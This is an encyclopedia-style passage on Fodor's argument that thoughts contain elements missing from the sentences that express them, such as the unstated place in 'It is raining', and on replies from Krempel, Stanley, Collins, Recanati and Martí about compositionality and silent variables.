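# Fodor's argument that thoughts contain elements missing from the sentences that express them, and the replies to it

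## Thoughts, sentences and their parts

Someone in London says "It is raining." Her remark is true if it is raining in London and false if it is not, whatever the weather in Paris. The thought she expresses therefore seems to be about London, but no word in her sentence names London or any other place. This raises the question of whether the thought has a part that the sentence lacks.

Philosophers of language and mind have argued over cases like this since the 1980s. In *Language, Thought and Compositionality* (2001), the American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that thoughts very often have parts with no counterpart in the sentences that express them. He concluded that meaning belongs first to thoughts and that sentences get theirs only from the thoughts they express. Some critics reply that the sentence contains the missing part but speakers don't pronounce it. Others say that hearers add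 it when they interpret the sentence, and others that the thought lacks it too. The philosopher of grammar Wolfram Hinzen holds that nothing is missing, because grammar already fixes what the speaker says.

### The language of thought

A thought here means a mental state with a complete content that can be true or false, such as the belief that it is raining. Fodor's theory of such states is the language of thought hypothesis, which holds that people think in a system of sentence-like mental representations, often called Mentalese. William of Ockham worked out the idea in detail around 1323, but its modern form dates from Fodor's 1975 book *The Language of Thought*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives the example of a mental word for whales and another for mammals, which can combine into a mental sentence meaning that whales are mammals. To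 believe that whales are mammals is to stand in a certain relation to that sentence. Philosophers often say that the sentence is in the thinker's "belief box", which is shorthand for whatever role in reasoning and action makes something a belief and not, say, a hope. Reasoning is a causal chain of mental sentences, in which *whales are mammals* and *Moby Dick is a whale* together bring about *Moby Dick is a mammal*.

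The slogan "sentences in the head" can mislead, because Mentalese is supposed to be common to the whole species and so is neither English nor any other spoken language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* stresses that thinkers cannot observe Mentalese by introspection. In the London case, the speaker cannot find out whether her thought has a part for London by listening to her inner voice, since the words she hears, "it is raining", are English.

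The hypothesis also does not require a mental sentence for everything that a person believes in some loose sense. Most people believe that there are no elephants on Jupiter without ever having thought about it. Fodor therefore restricted his claim to states that play a causal role in the mind. Daniel Dennett raised a related worry with the example of a chess program. The designer of a rival program complained that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". This description was very useful for predicting the program's play, although no line of the program represented any such rule. Fodor replied that a system may follow a rule for handling representations without containing a representation of the rule. This reply is reasonable, but it could also apply to thoughts about rain. A person who only ever thinks about the weather where she is might treat all her rain thoughts as thoughts about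 that place, without needing a mental word for it.

A constituent is a part of a thought or a sentence that contributes to its meaning, and the constituents of thoughts are concepts. In "Anna sang and Ben danced", the words "Anna sang" form a constituent. The words "sang and Ben" don't, because they mean nothing as a unit. Fodor meant "part" literally. Whenever a complex representation occurs in someone's mind, its constituents occur there too, much as writing down a sentence involves writing down its words.

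This claim is easily confused with the weaker claim that propositions have parts, which many philosophers, including Frege and Russell, accepted. The proposition expressed is what a speaker says on an occasion, the thing that is true or false. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that one can accept that the proposition has parts and still deny that the speaker's mental state has matching ones. So London might be part of what the speaker says even if nothing in her head stands for London.

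### Compositionality, and the case for it

A system of representation is compositional if the parts of a complex expression, together with their arrangement, fix its meaning. Take "brown cow". Anyone who knows what "brown" means, what "cow" means and what it is in English to put such an adjective before a noun can work out that a brown cow is a cow that is brown. There is no further fact to learn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) gives a formal version, which goes back to the logician Richard Montague. Write m(e) for the meaning of an expression e, and let F be a grammatical rule that joins expressions e₁ to eₖ into a larger one. The language is compositional if for every such rule F there is a function G on meanings such that

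m(F(e₁, …, eₖ)) = G(m(e₁), …, m(eₖ)).

In the example, F puts the adjective before the noun. If the meaning of "brown" is the set of brown things and the meaning of "cow" is the set of cows, G returns the set of things that belong to both. G takes only the meanings of the parts as inputs, and the choice of G depends only on the grammatical rule. So the speaker, her surroundings and her purposes can affect the meaning of the whole only by affecting the meaning of a part.

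One argument that thoughts are built from parts starts from productivity, since there seems to be no limit to the new thoughts a person can have. Hardly anyone has wondered how many kilograms of fresh citrus go to Antarctic research stations each year (the example comes from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science), yet anyone can start wondering immediately. A finite brain cannot hold a separate ready-made representation for each of indefinitely many thoughts, so it has to build them from a finite stock of concepts, using rules that can be applied again to their own results. The content of each new thought has to follow from its parts and their arrangement, because otherwise the thinker could not have a thought with that content for the first time.

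The premise that our capacity for thought is unlimited is open to doubt, because nobody has ever had more than finitely many thoughts. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, who modelled the mind as a network of simple connected units, declined to infer an unlimited capacity from a finite record. They pointed to sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which are grammatical but which almost no reader can understand. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that such failures show a shortage of memory, and that other sentences with clauses inside clauses, such as the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built, are easy to follow. That seems right about the rhyme, but it hardly proves an unlimited capacity. Fodor and Pylyshyn agreed to treat the matter as moot and rested their case on an argument that doesn't assume one.

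Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic, in that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They began with language and asked the reader to imagine someone who learns English from an enormous phrase book. He might master "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and have no idea how to say that it is raining, or that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never in this position. The obvious explanation is that they know a pattern (noun phrase, verb, noun phrase) and can put either noun phrase in either place. Extending this explanation to thought requires another premise, that to understand a sentence is to have the thought it expresses. If so, anyone who understands both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" can think both thoughts, and the explanation should carry over: the two thoughts have the same constituents in a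 different order. The constituents must also mean the same in both thoughts. If the concept of loving stood for a different relation in each, the thoughts would not be related in content as they plainly are.

A thought needs its constituents arranged in a structure, not just listed, because the arrangement determines who goes with which verb. Suppose the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally were just a set of features: John as agent, loving, Mary as patient, Bill as agent, hating, Sally as patient. The belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary would then be the same set.

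Systematicity is the stronger of the two arguments because it assumes so little, but its evidence comes mostly from what people say and understand. For infants and animals, its defenders appeal instead to learning, claiming that a creature that can learn that one thing stands in some relation to another can also learn the reverse. For adults, the argument's conclusion about thought rests on evidence about language, and in 1988 the argument supported compositional structure in both. By 2001 Fodor was defending compositionality for thought but denying it of English, because English sentences can leave out parts of the thoughts they express.

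### How words fall short of thoughts

Words can fail to match a thought in several ways, most of them harmless. The most familiar is ambiguity. "Bank" can mean a financial institution or the side of a river, and "big dogs and cats" may or may not imply that the cats are big. Once the hearer has chosen a meaning, every part of the thought has a counterpart in the words.

In ellipsis, the speaker leaves words out because the hearer can recover them from other words nearby. In "Anna has read the letter, and Ben has too", the first clause supplies the missing words "read the letter", and putting them back would not change what the speaker says.

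The contribution of some words varies with the context. If someone points at John on 4 January 2000 and says "He left two days ago", she says that John left on 2 January. Philosophers distinguish the standing meaning of "he", which every competent speaker knows, from its occasion meaning, which in this case is John. The standing meaning does not include John, but the sentence does contain a word that refers to him.

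"It is raining" fits none of these descriptions. The philosopher John Perry made the example famous in his 1986 paper "Thought without Representation". In his version, as Vallée (2018) retells it, Perry's son looked out of the window in Palo Alto and reported rain, which put an end to the day's tennis. Perry called the place an unarticulated constituent, meaning an element of the proposition expressed that corresponds to no element of the sentence. In this dispute, a sentence is called inexplicit if it lacks a counterpart for some constituent of the thought it expresses.

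The missing constituent is the hard case because compositionality requires what a sentence expresses on a given occasion to follow from its structure and from what its parts express on that occasion. Choosing a sense for "bank", restoring the words about the letter and assigning John to "he" all meet this requirement, since each settles the meaning of something that belongs to the sentence. When "It is raining" is used to say that it is raining in London, no part of the sentence seems to mean London. The "it" is an impersonal pronoun that refers to nothing, and the tense of the verb gives the time but not the place. Calling "rain" ambiguous would give it as many meanings as there are places where rain can fall. Vallée points out that raining is an event and that events happen somewhere. This guarantees that there is a place, but something more is needed to make that place London.

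A natural suggestion is that "It is raining" has an unpronounced part that stands for the place. Linguists have independent reasons to posit such parts. "Somebody loves everybody" can mean that one person loves all people or that each person has someone who loves them. Many linguists trace the difference to the sentence's logical form, the level of grammatical structure that determines its interpretation. On their analysis, "somebody" and "everybody" appear there in a different order for each reading and leave silent markers in the subject and object positions. Other linguists, such as Pauline Jacobson, get both readings without silent elements, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any single piece of evidence is unlikely to decide between the two approaches. It is therefore reasonable to propose a silent place in "It is raining", but the proposal needs its own evidence.

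It is also possible that the speaker only suggested London, and that it was not part of what she said. If a friend asks the Londoner whether she would like a walk in the park and she answers "It is raining," she has said that it is raining and suggested that she would rather stay in. The British philosopher Paul Grice, who drew this distinction in lectures of 1967, called what a speaker suggests in this way an implicature. She can withdraw the suggestion without contradicting herself ("It is raining, but let's go anyway"), and if she loves walking in the rain, her answer was misleading but true. Nobody expects the parts of a sentence to determine its implicatures, so if she merely suggests London, "It is raining" does not threaten compositionality. The obvious objection is that most people would call her remark false, and not just misleading, if London were dry and only Paris wet.

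In *The Myth of Unarticulated Constituents*, Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore accept that the sentence expresses a proposition that is neutral about location. They hold that hearers look for a place because where it is raining determines whether they get wet. Hinzen also denies that anything is missing, on grammatical grounds. Perry allowed that a thought about the local weather may contain no representation of the place, which the thinker's situation supplies instead. But Beñat Esnaola argues that Perry still counted the place among the conditions for the thought's truth, and that readers who think otherwise have misread him.

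| Where London comes in | What the sentence and the thought contain | Does the thought have a part that the sentence lacks? |
|---|---|---|
| Silently in the sentence | The sentence has an unpronounced element, which stands for London on this occasion; the thought has a matching constituent | No |
| Only in the thought | The thought has a constituent for London; the sentence has none, pronounced or silent | Yes (Fodor's answer) |
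| Only in the situation that the thought is about | Neither has a part for London, but the weather in London decides whether the thought is true | No (Perry's answer for simple cases) |
| In no part of what the speaker says | The sentence expresses, in full, that it is raining; any interest in London comes from the speaker and hearer | No, as far as what she says goes |

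## Fodor's argument, premise by premise

Fodor rejected the British philosopher David Pears's claim that a sentence must transmit a thought in its entirety. If the Londoner says "It is raining" and her friend understands her, he ends up with the thought she had, and it is natural to suppose that he got all of it from her words. Fodor agreed that the friend ends up with the whole thought, but he held that the sentence gives the friend only some of it and the friend works out the rest.

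In a 2001 paper that began as a lecture in a series for the millennium, Fodor asked whether language gets its meaning from thought or thought from language. A signal flag that means "I have a diver down" has that meaning only because a code book pairs it with a sentence, so the flag's content derives from the sentence's. If sentences in turn derive their content from thoughts, and thoughts don't derive theirs from some further kind of representation, then thoughts have underived content, or "content in the first instance". Fodor expected compositionality to settle the matter, because whatever has underived content must be compositional and, he argued, English isn't.

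### The steps of the argument

Krempel (2019), in *Can Compositionality Solve the Thought-or-Language Problem?*, goes through the argument in detail. With short quotations from Fodor, it runs as follows:

1. The content of a sentence is the thought that it expresses. Fodor calls the idea that the two contents differ "preposterous".
2. If a language is compositional, the constituents of its sentences correspond to the constituents of the thoughts they express. This is because a compositional sentence has a meaning "inherited from the semantic values of its constituents, together with their arrangement".
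3. Often they do not correspond. A sentence may be "inexplicit with respect to the content of the thought it expresses".
4. Therefore "language is pretty clearly not compositional".
5. Underived content must be compositional. Content is "compositional in whatever it is underived in".
6. Thought does not have the defect that sentences have, since "a thought can't be inexplicit with respect to its own content".
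7. Therefore thought has content in the first instance, and sentences get their content from it.

The argument also assumes that either thought or language has underived content and that the other derives its content from it. Fodor does not consider a third option, such as the view that the two acquire their content together and neither explains the other.

Premise 1 is ambiguous, although it looks obvious because people use sentences to express thoughts. "The content of a sentence" can mean either the proposition a speaker expresses on a particular occasion or the sentence's standing meaning. Someone who finds "It's three o'clock" on a scrap of paper can understand its standing meaning just by knowing the words and the grammar. Krempel points out that standing meaning could be perfectly compositional even if the proposition expressed is not, and that standing meaning may be all we need to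 explain how people understand new sentences. Fodor could answer that standing meaning is the wrong thing to compare with thought, because a belief is true or false and the standing meaning of such a sentence is not yet either. That seems fair, but it narrows his conclusion, because English would then fail to be compositional only with respect to what people say with it on particular occasions.

Premise 2 requires more of compositionality than Montague's formula does. The formula requires only that a suitable function exist, which is a weak requirement. Krempel quotes the philosopher Zoltán Szabó's remark that there is probably a function from each country's gross domestic product to the number of its bald citizens, though the first hardly determines the second. *The Compositionality of Meaning and Content* (Werning, Machery and Schurz 2005) reports a similar but more rigorous result by the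 logician Wilfrid Hodges, who proved that any language with a specified syntax can have a compositional semantics, although this no longer holds in general once the meanings of its simplest expressions are constrained. If compositionality required only that a function exist, a few inexplicit sentences could hardly show that English lacks it.

Fodor took compositionality to mean that the content of a complex expression is all and only what its parts and their arrangement contribute. So a compositional sentence has to be explicit: everything in the thought must have a source in the sentence. Reinaldo Elugardo, who replied to the 2001 paper, objects that compositionality does not require the parts of a sentence to match the parts of its content one to one. He has a point. If "bachelor" expressed a complex concept made up of *unmarried* and *man*, one word would match two concepts but still supply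 both. (Fodor himself denied that ordinary words are complex in this way.) However, Krempel replies that if a thought includes the afternoon and no part of the sentence means *afternoon*, then the parts of the sentence don't determine its content, whether or not the match is one to one. Fodor can therefore rely on the weaker premise that every constituent of the thought must come from something in the sentence, even if it has no word to itself.

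Some phrases only appear to violate this requirement. A big ant is not a big thing, so the rule that worked for "brown cow" gives the wrong result for "big ant". In an interview with Jönsson and Brinck (2005), *Compositionality and Other Issues in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, Fodor said that a big ant is big for an ant, and that the difficulty for semanticists is choosing among several compositional ways of getting this result. The noun "ant" supplies the standard of comparison, so the phrase itself contains what is needed to express the thought. Fodor's argument requires a sentence in which nothing supplies the missing constituent.

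### From the clock to the book on the table

The first candidate is "It's three o'clock", said in mid-afternoon to someone who asks the time. According to Fodor, the speaker means that it is three o'clock in the afternoon, here and now. No part of her sentence means *afternoon*, and she could use the same words twelve hours later to say that it is three at night. Nor does any part name the place, although three in the afternoon in Paris is a different time in Chicago.

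Krempel treats this as Fodor's main example, but Fodor sets it aside as too easy, because the gap is small and everyone can see how to fill it. A defender of compositionality can say that "It's three o'clock" is short for a longer sentence, as "Ben has too" was, or that it contains an unpronounced "here" and "now". The thought also may not include the afternoon at all. A person who glances at the clock in a long meeting may think only that it is three o'clock. She would never confuse this with three at night, but that may be because she knows it is daytime, not because each of her thoughts about the time repeats that fact.

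"The book is on the table" is a better example because it looks complete. It has a subject and a verb, and it says where the book is. To find out what its parts contribute, one needs an account of the word "the", and the classic account is Bertrand Russell's, from 1905. On Russell's analysis, "the book" does not name anything. The sentence says that there is exactly one book, that there is exactly one table, and that the first is on the second. In logical notation:

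∃x∃y [Book(x) ∧ ∀z(Book(z) → z = x) ∧ Table(y) ∧ ∀w(Table(w) → w = y) ∧ On(x, y)]

The formula means that there are an x and a y such that x is a book, any book is identical with x, y is a table, any table is identical with y, and x is on y. "Book", "table" and "is on" each contribute a predicate. Each "the" contributes the claims that something of the relevant kind exists and that nothing else is of that kind. The parts of the sentence and their arrangement therefore fix all of its content, as compositionality requires.

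Under Russell's formula, the sentence "The book is on the table" is false, and everybody knows it, because the world contains millions of books and tables. Suppose Anna has borrowed a novel from Ben. He comes to collect it, and she calls from the next room, "The book is on the table." If the novel is on the kitchen table, she has told him something true, so the thought she conveys can't be the one in Russell's formula. Her thought concerns one particular book and one particular table, and something in it has to single them out, but she says only *book* and *table*.

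It is hard to treat Anna's sentence as a mere abbreviation, because there are many natural ways to restore the words she left out, whereas the clock example had only one. She might have said "the book that you lent me", "the book that you came for" or "the novel in the kitchen". Each description fits the same book but gives a different thought, and probably neither Anna nor Ben could say which one her sentence abbreviates. This also creates some difficulty for Fodor, who has to say that Anna's thought contains some definite concept of the book even though she can't tell us which. He can reply that a speaker has no introspective access to Mentalese, and that her concept of the book need not be equivalent to any description she could give in English.

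Another repair is to treat "the book" as a demonstrative, a word like "that" whose reference depends on what the speaker is pointing at or attending to. Anna's sentence would then mean roughly "That book is on that table." It would have a constituent that stands for the novel on this occasion, just as "he" can stand for John, and compositionality would be preserved. Fodor rejects the proposal, and the two expressions do behave differently. Anna can say "The book is on the table" from the next room, with nothing to point at, to someone who can't see either object. A librarian can write it on a note about a reserved title she has never looked at, for a reader she has never met. If she wrote "That book is on that table" instead, the reader wouldn't know which book or table she meant.

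Fodor objected more generally to repairs of this kind. He wrote that formal semanticists, who study meaning with the tools of logic, have a house rule that one must "hold onto the compositionality of natural language, whatever the cost in face implausibility". He thought they put a demonstrative in "the book" because the sentence would not be compositional without it, not because the phrase looks or behaves like one. This is a reasonable complaint about method, since it would be circular to posit a hidden element to preserve compositionality and then cite that element as evidence for compositionality. But it doesn't show that the hidden element is absent, because there may be other evidence for it. The example also assumes Russell's analysis, or something close to it, of what the words themselves contribute, and rival accounts of "the" would change the size of the gap between sentence and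 thought or close it.

### Communication as negotiation

If Anna's sentence doesn't contain her whole thought, Ben has to get the rest from somewhere else. Fodor describes communication as a kind of negotiation between speaker and hearer. Anna wants Ben to have a certain thought, and she chooses words that will be enough for him, given what both of them know. Ben knows that there are many books in the world and that Anna knows this too, so he doesn't take her to be saying that there is only one. He looks for a book that she could expect him to think of, and since he came to fetch his novel, he settles on that. He still learns from her words that the thing is a book and not a lamp, and that it is on the table and not under it.

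The negotiation becomes noticeable when it fails. If Ben has lent her two books, he may ask which one she means, and she will add "the novel", which she left out at first because she thought he wouldn't need it. Krempel connects this with Grice's maxim that speakers should not say more than the hearer needs, and with Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's view that speakers leave out what both sides already know. A person who spelled out every part of every thought would be slow and tedious, and would often tell people things they already knew.

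Fodor can therefore answer Pears that communication succeeds if the hearer ends up with the right thought, even if the sentence doesn't transmit all of it. This is convincing as far as it goes, but it leaves open what the sentence contains. If "the book" had an unpronounced part that called for some way of singling out the book, Ben would still have to work out from the situation what Anna has in mind, and in the same way. The need for negotiation shows that Ben can't tell from the words alone which book it is, but not that the grammar of the sentence has no place for that information.

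Fodor preferred to attribute such unpronounced parts to thoughts rather than to English sentences. Philosophers and linguists commonly hold that an English sentence is compositional at the level of its logical form, which can be very abstract. In the interview with Jönsson and Brinck, Fodor said that one can describe this work either as discovering how abstract the underlying structure of English is, or as representing the thoughts that English speakers express and not English at all. He joked that a working linguist will find about thirty-two clauses in the deep structure of "John runs", which he found a little hard to believe of the sentence.

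On this view, semanticists who think they are studying the meaning of English are really studying the semantics of thought. Their results would still hold, but as results about thought. Russell's formula, or a version improved to single out the book, could be a good description of a sentence of Mentalese. But if an unpronounced element affects which English sentences are grammatical, or which readings the grammar allows, then it belongs to English. If it is needed only to give the sentence the right meaning, Fodor's description is at least as good as the semanticists'. Fodor said in the interview that whether language has a semantic level of its own is "a sort of an empirical issue".

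### The version of 2005 and 2008

When Fodor denied that language is compositional, he contradicted much of his own work, including the 1988 paper with Pylyshyn. Even in the 2001 paper, a few pages before the denial, he says that human thought and human language are both productive and systematic and that "the only way that they could be is by being compositional". In 2002 he and Ernie Lepore published *The Compositionality Papers*, whose introduction again treats language as compositional.

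Jönsson and Brinck asked him which view he held. Fodor answered that there was "an exoteric and an esoteric doctrine". He said he had spent years arguing with behaviourists and associationists, against whom he needed to show only that something has compositional structure, and that examples from language were easier and more public than examples from thought. On whether the theory is about language or thought, his guess was that languages like English are not compositional and in fact have no semantics at all, only a syntax. This goes further than his 2001 paper, where he held that sentences have content, which they get from thoughts. The two statements are compatible if by "no semantics" he meant that English has no rules of its own for building sentence meanings out of word meanings, so that its sentences mean whatever the thoughts behind them mean.

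Fodor restated his position in *LOT 2: The Language of Thought Revisited* (2008). He holds that a thought is compositional because its content is "entirely determined by its structure together with the content of its constituent concepts". Krempel reports that Fodor puts the claim about language in a footnote, where he says he is "inclined to think" that only thought is compositional in the first instance and that the apparent productivity and systematicity of languages are "parasitic" on those of thoughts. In another footnote, he describes logical form as "a level of description not of English, but of Mentalese". He also argues that Mentalese can have two names where English has one, as when a man hears of Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the politician and doesn't realise that they are the same person.

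Fodor's remark about parasitism is meant to explain why, if English isn't compositional, everyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". He says that everyone who can have one thought can have the other, and that language gets this pattern from the thoughts it expresses. Krempel finds this hard to accept because the two sentences share their words and grammatical structure, and it would be strange if those shared features had no part in explaining why people who understand one understand the other. She seems to be right, since a hearer who had the thoughts but didn't know what "loves" means, or which noun names the lover, would not understand either sentence. Speakers need some regular way of getting from words and their order to concepts and their order, and that is already a large part of a compositional semantics.

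Krempel therefore suggests that compositionality in language comes in degrees. The words and grammar of "It's three o'clock" don't determine everything the speaker says, but they determine a lot, and nobody can use the sentence literally to say that it is four. Fodor's examples are consistent with this more modest view. For his larger conclusion, he needs the claims that language is not fully compositional and that underived content requires full compositionality.

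### Three claims of different strength

The weakest claim in the paper is that some thoughts have constituents that match nothing in the sentences expressing them. It depends on premise 3 and the assumption that thoughts literally have parts, and one good example would establish it. In that example, as with the rain in London, the extra element must belong both to the thought and to what the speaker says, and the sentence must not contain it in unpronounced form. Someone could accept all this about Anna's remark without taking a view on whether language or thought comes first.

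The claim that language is not compositional needs premises 1 and 2 as well. Someone who distinguishes a sentence's standing meaning from the proposition it is used to express can accept that Anna's thought has parts that her words lack and still say that English is compositional, because its standing meanings are. The claim also depends on what a compositional language is required to do. If it must determine what people say with every one of its sentences, a single inexplicit sentence is enough to show that a language isn't compositional. If it only has to provide an explicit sentence for every thought, inexplicit sentences don't count against it so long as speakers could have said more. Krempel suggests that "it is right now three o'clock in the afternoon here in Paris" might be fully explicit. This isn't obvious, because the sentence contains "the afternoon", which on Russell's analysis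 implies that there has only ever been one afternoon. "The" is so common in English that the problem in Fodor's example about the book could affect a great many attempts to be explicit.

The strongest claim is that thought has priority, which means that sentences have their content because thoughts have theirs. This follows from the conclusion that language isn't compositional, premise 5 (that underived content must be compositional), and the assumption that either thought or language has underived content. The first two imply that language doesn't have underived content, so thought must. Premise 6 is not needed for this result, but without it someone could run the same argument against thought. If thoughts were also inexplicit about their own content, neither thought nor language could have underived content, and one of the assumptions would have to be false.

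Fodor defends premise 6 by saying that "a thought just is its content", so a thought can't contain more or less than its content. Anna may leave Ben to work out which book her words are about, but she doesn't have to work out which book her own thought is about. The defence is brief, given how heavily the argument depends on the premise. Krempel objects that the defence takes the priority of thought over language for granted, though she doesn't conclude that language comes first. Speakers' intentions often explain what their words mean, most clearly when they speak figuratively, which gives some support to the priority of thought whether or not English is compositional.

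## Three accounts of the missing place in "It is raining"

The weakest of Fodor's claims needs only one good example, and the Londoner's remark about the rain is the obvious candidate. Most people would judge it by the weather in London, but philosophers who accept this judgement disagree about whether London comes in through the sentence, through the thought alone or only through the situation. (In *The Myth of Unarticulated Constituents*, Cappelen and Lepore reject the judgement itself.)

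### A silent variable

In "Context and Logical Form" (2000), Jason Stanley traced "all truth-conditional effects of extra-linguistic context" to logical form. He meant that the situation affects what a speaker says only by giving a value to something in her sentence. Zeman (2011) calls this position radical because it minimizes the influence of context on truth.

A silent variable is an unpronounced part of logical form whose value, like a pronoun's, comes from context or from another phrase. If Klaus points at a stranger and asks "Who is he?", the situation gives "he" its value. In "Every student thinks that he is a genius", the value can come from "every student", so that each student thinks this of himself. Philosophers say that "every student" then binds the pronoun, and they call a pronoun free if its value comes from the situation. Martí (2006), in *Unarticulated Constituents Revisited*,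 points out that some unpronounced elements also have both uses. "John is short" may be true if the conversation is about basketball players and false if it is about children in kindergarten, so the situation supplies the group for comparison. In "Most species have members that are small", the group varies with the species, since a small whale is small for a whale.

Stanley argues that "It is raining" contains a silent variable for a place. His evidence is a longer sentence, "Every time John lights a cigarette, it rains." Suppose John lights one cigarette in London on Monday and another in Madrid on Tuesday. On the most natural reading, the sentence is true if it rains in London when he lights the first and in Madrid when he lights the second. If it rains only in London on both occasions, the sentence is false. Using t for times and l for places, the reading is:

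∀t ∀l [John lights a cigarette at t in l → it rains at t in l]

For any time and place, if John lights a cigarette at that time in that place, it rains then and there. The last l in the formula stands for the place of the rain. The quantifier ∀l binds it, so it takes the same value as the place of the lighting.

No single place that the situation might supply would produce this reading. London gives the wrong result for Tuesday, and Madrid gives the wrong result for Monday. The place has to change as John moves about, and according to Stanley, this happens only if a quantifier binds a variable in the sentence's logical form. The clause "it rains" must therefore contain a place variable when it follows "every time John lights a cigarette". It would be odd if the same clause lost the variable whenever it stood alone, so "It is raining" must contain one too. There the variable is free, and the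 situation gives it a value. On this account, the Londoner's sentence and her thought match:

- Sentence: *it is raining in l*, where "in l" is silent and l stands for London on this occasion.
- Thought: *it is raining in London*.

Defenders of the silent element disagree about what it is. Martí takes its value to be a function that turns one predicate into another, rather than a place. When Luisa and Klaus check the forecast for a weekend in Paris and Luisa says "It's raining!", the function takes the predicate "raining" and returns "raining in Paris". The silent element thus works like an adjunct, an optional phrase such as "in Paris" that speakers can usually drop from a true sentence without making it false. The cigarette sentence needs two functions. One, f, maps each time at which John lights a cigarette to the place where he lights it, and the other, g, maps a place to the corresponding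 adjunct. Applying g(f(t)) to "rains" gives "rains at the place where John lights a cigarette at t", which is the reading Stanley describes.

In *Weather predicates, binding, and radical contextualism*, Elbourne (2020) proposes a silent definite description, "the location occupied by x". For the Londoner, x can be the speaker. In the cigarette sentence, x can be John throughout, and the place changes because John travels from London to Madrid. If that is right, the sentence has a silent element that involves a place, but the quantifier needs to bind only the time at which John occupies the location, not a variable for places.

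### From the reading to the structure

The philosopher John Collins objects that this kind of argument infers grammatical structure from what sentences mean to us. In *Syntax, More or Less* (2007), Collins examined work by Stanley and others and concluded that, if recent theories of syntax are right, a sentence's structure contains both too much and too little to match what people say with it. "It is raining" can illustrate both problems. English grammar requires the word "it", which adds nothing to what the Londoner says. The place does add something, but the grammar of "rain" doesn't seem to require a phrase for it.

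Collins developed the point in *Linguistic pragmatism and weather reporting* (2020), which analyses the syntax and meaning of weather reports in full. He concludes that sentences like "It is raining" and "It is sunny" lack the linguistic resources to produce the place-specific readings people ordinarily give them. François Recanati, who defends a similar view, notes that Collins approves of a complaint by Stephen Neale. Neale objected that people who assume a match between a sentence and its content treat logical form like "some garish Christmas tree" and hang a new light on it wherever it looks too dark.

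Collins observes that "Wherever I go, it rains" can mean that it rains in each place the speaker goes to, or that it rains *here* whichever place she goes to, as she might complain if her garden got rained on every time she went away. This is no great difficulty for Stanley, since pronouns behave in the same way. In "Every student thinks that he is a genius", "he" can refer to each student or to a man across the room. Collins doesn't say whether "Everywhere I go, it rains" allows the second reading. It seems much harder to hear there, perhaps because "everywhere I go" already specifies where it rains, just as "in London" would.

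A phrase at the start of a sentence can produce an apparent case of binding simply by saying where something happens. An argument like Stanley's concerns nouns and uses the sentence "In most of Bill's classes, he fails three Frenchmen." People naturally take "three Frenchmen" to mean three Frenchmen in each class, which suggests that "Frenchmen" comes with a silent variable for the class.

Collins replies that the opening phrase cannot modify "three Frenchmen" alone. "With binoculars, Mary saw Bill" can only mean that Mary used the binoculars, whereas "Mary saw Bill with binoculars" can also mean that Bill had them. Similarly, "in most of Bill's classes" specifies where the failing happens. Collins imagines that Bill teaches English to Frenchmen at home and marks their work during the maths classes he gives at a high school. The failing then happens in the maths classes, though the Frenchmen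 aren't in them. The effect is easier to notice in "In most of Bill's classes, he telephones three Frenchmen", which suggests that Bill makes calls during class. Nobody would suppose that the Frenchmen were his pupils. So hearers may get the original reading from what they know about teachers and failing, without a silent variable.

The cigarette sentence might work in the same way. The opening clause brings to mind a series of events, each with its own time and place, and the hearer assumes that the rain falls where John is smoking. Collins says that judgements about what a sentence can mean are "invariably amenable to a pragmatic explanation", meaning that the way hearers reason about speakers can always explain them. A defender of the silent variable therefore needs evidence from syntax itself.

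Elbourne has offered evidence of this sort. His examples involve donkey owners who see that it is raining, and he argues that the place of the rain varies with the owners on only one reading and is fixed on the others. A limit on the available readings is better evidence for silent grammar than a single natural reading, because a hearer who could supply any place that made sense would presumably find several readings on which the place varies. Recanati argues that Elbourne's evidence doesn't hold up against Collins.

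### The weatherman

Recanati, the linguist Robyn Carston, and Sperber and Wilson all hold that hearers routinely add to what a sentence gives them to work out what the speaker said. Someone who refuses a sandwich at eleven in the morning by saying "I've had breakfast" says that she has had breakfast that day. Her statement would be false if she had last had breakfast on an earlier day. Her words don't mention the day, and on this view her sentence contains no silent element that stands for it. Hearers add it through free enrichment, a process of understanding that supplies elements the grammar of the sentence does not require. According to Recanati, the process "takes place purely for pragmatic reasons".

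Unlike an implicature, the added element belongs to what the speaker says. On this account, the Londoner's sentence and her thought come apart:

- Sentence: *it is raining*, with no element for the place.
- Thought: *it is raining in London*.

Fodor needs this account. Defending it means showing that the grammar doesn't require a place. Alison Hall, in *Enrichment*, explains why this often depends on whether hearers have to supply one. Hearers must find a value for "he" because the word requires one. If they also had to find a place whenever someone said "It is raining", the sentence would plausibly contain an unpronounced word that required it.

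Recanati therefore looked for a case in which somebody says "It is raining" and no place is needed. In his example, rain has become very rare and important, and the authorities have put rain detectors all over the territory. The detectors all ring the same bell in a monitoring room, where a light on a board shows which one set it off. After weeks of drought the bell rings. The weatherman is in the next room, where he can hear the bell but not see the board, and he shouts "It's raining!" He has no idea where it is raining, but he has plainly said something, and what he has said seems to be that it is raining somewhere or other.

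If this is right, the place in "It is raining" is unlike the man in "Who is he?" The weatherman's sentence expresses something complete, whereas "Who is he?", asked with no man in sight or in the conversation, does not. All rain falls somewhere, but Recanati points out that every action, including dancing, also takes place somewhere. Yet nobody who says "Mary danced" thereby says where she danced, or even that she danced somewhere. He concludes that the verb "rain" doesn't require a place any more than "dance" does. When the Londoner's remark is about London, this is because London is what matters in her conversation. In a later article, *It is raining (somewhere)*, he wrote that tacit reference to a place happens for pragmatic reasons and is not evidence about the meaning of weather verbs.

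Martí has two replies. The first is to accept everything Recanati claims about the weatherman and propose that the silent variable is optional, so the grammar can build "It is raining" with or without it. With the variable, the weatherman's sentence would fail in the way "Who is he?" fails, because the weatherman has no particular place in mind. Without it, the sentence is complete, and everyone knows that rain must fall somewhere. Klaus could in principle understand Luisa's remark without the variable, but rain somewhere or other would be irrelevant to their weekend in Paris. So he settles on the structure with the variable and takes its value to be Paris.

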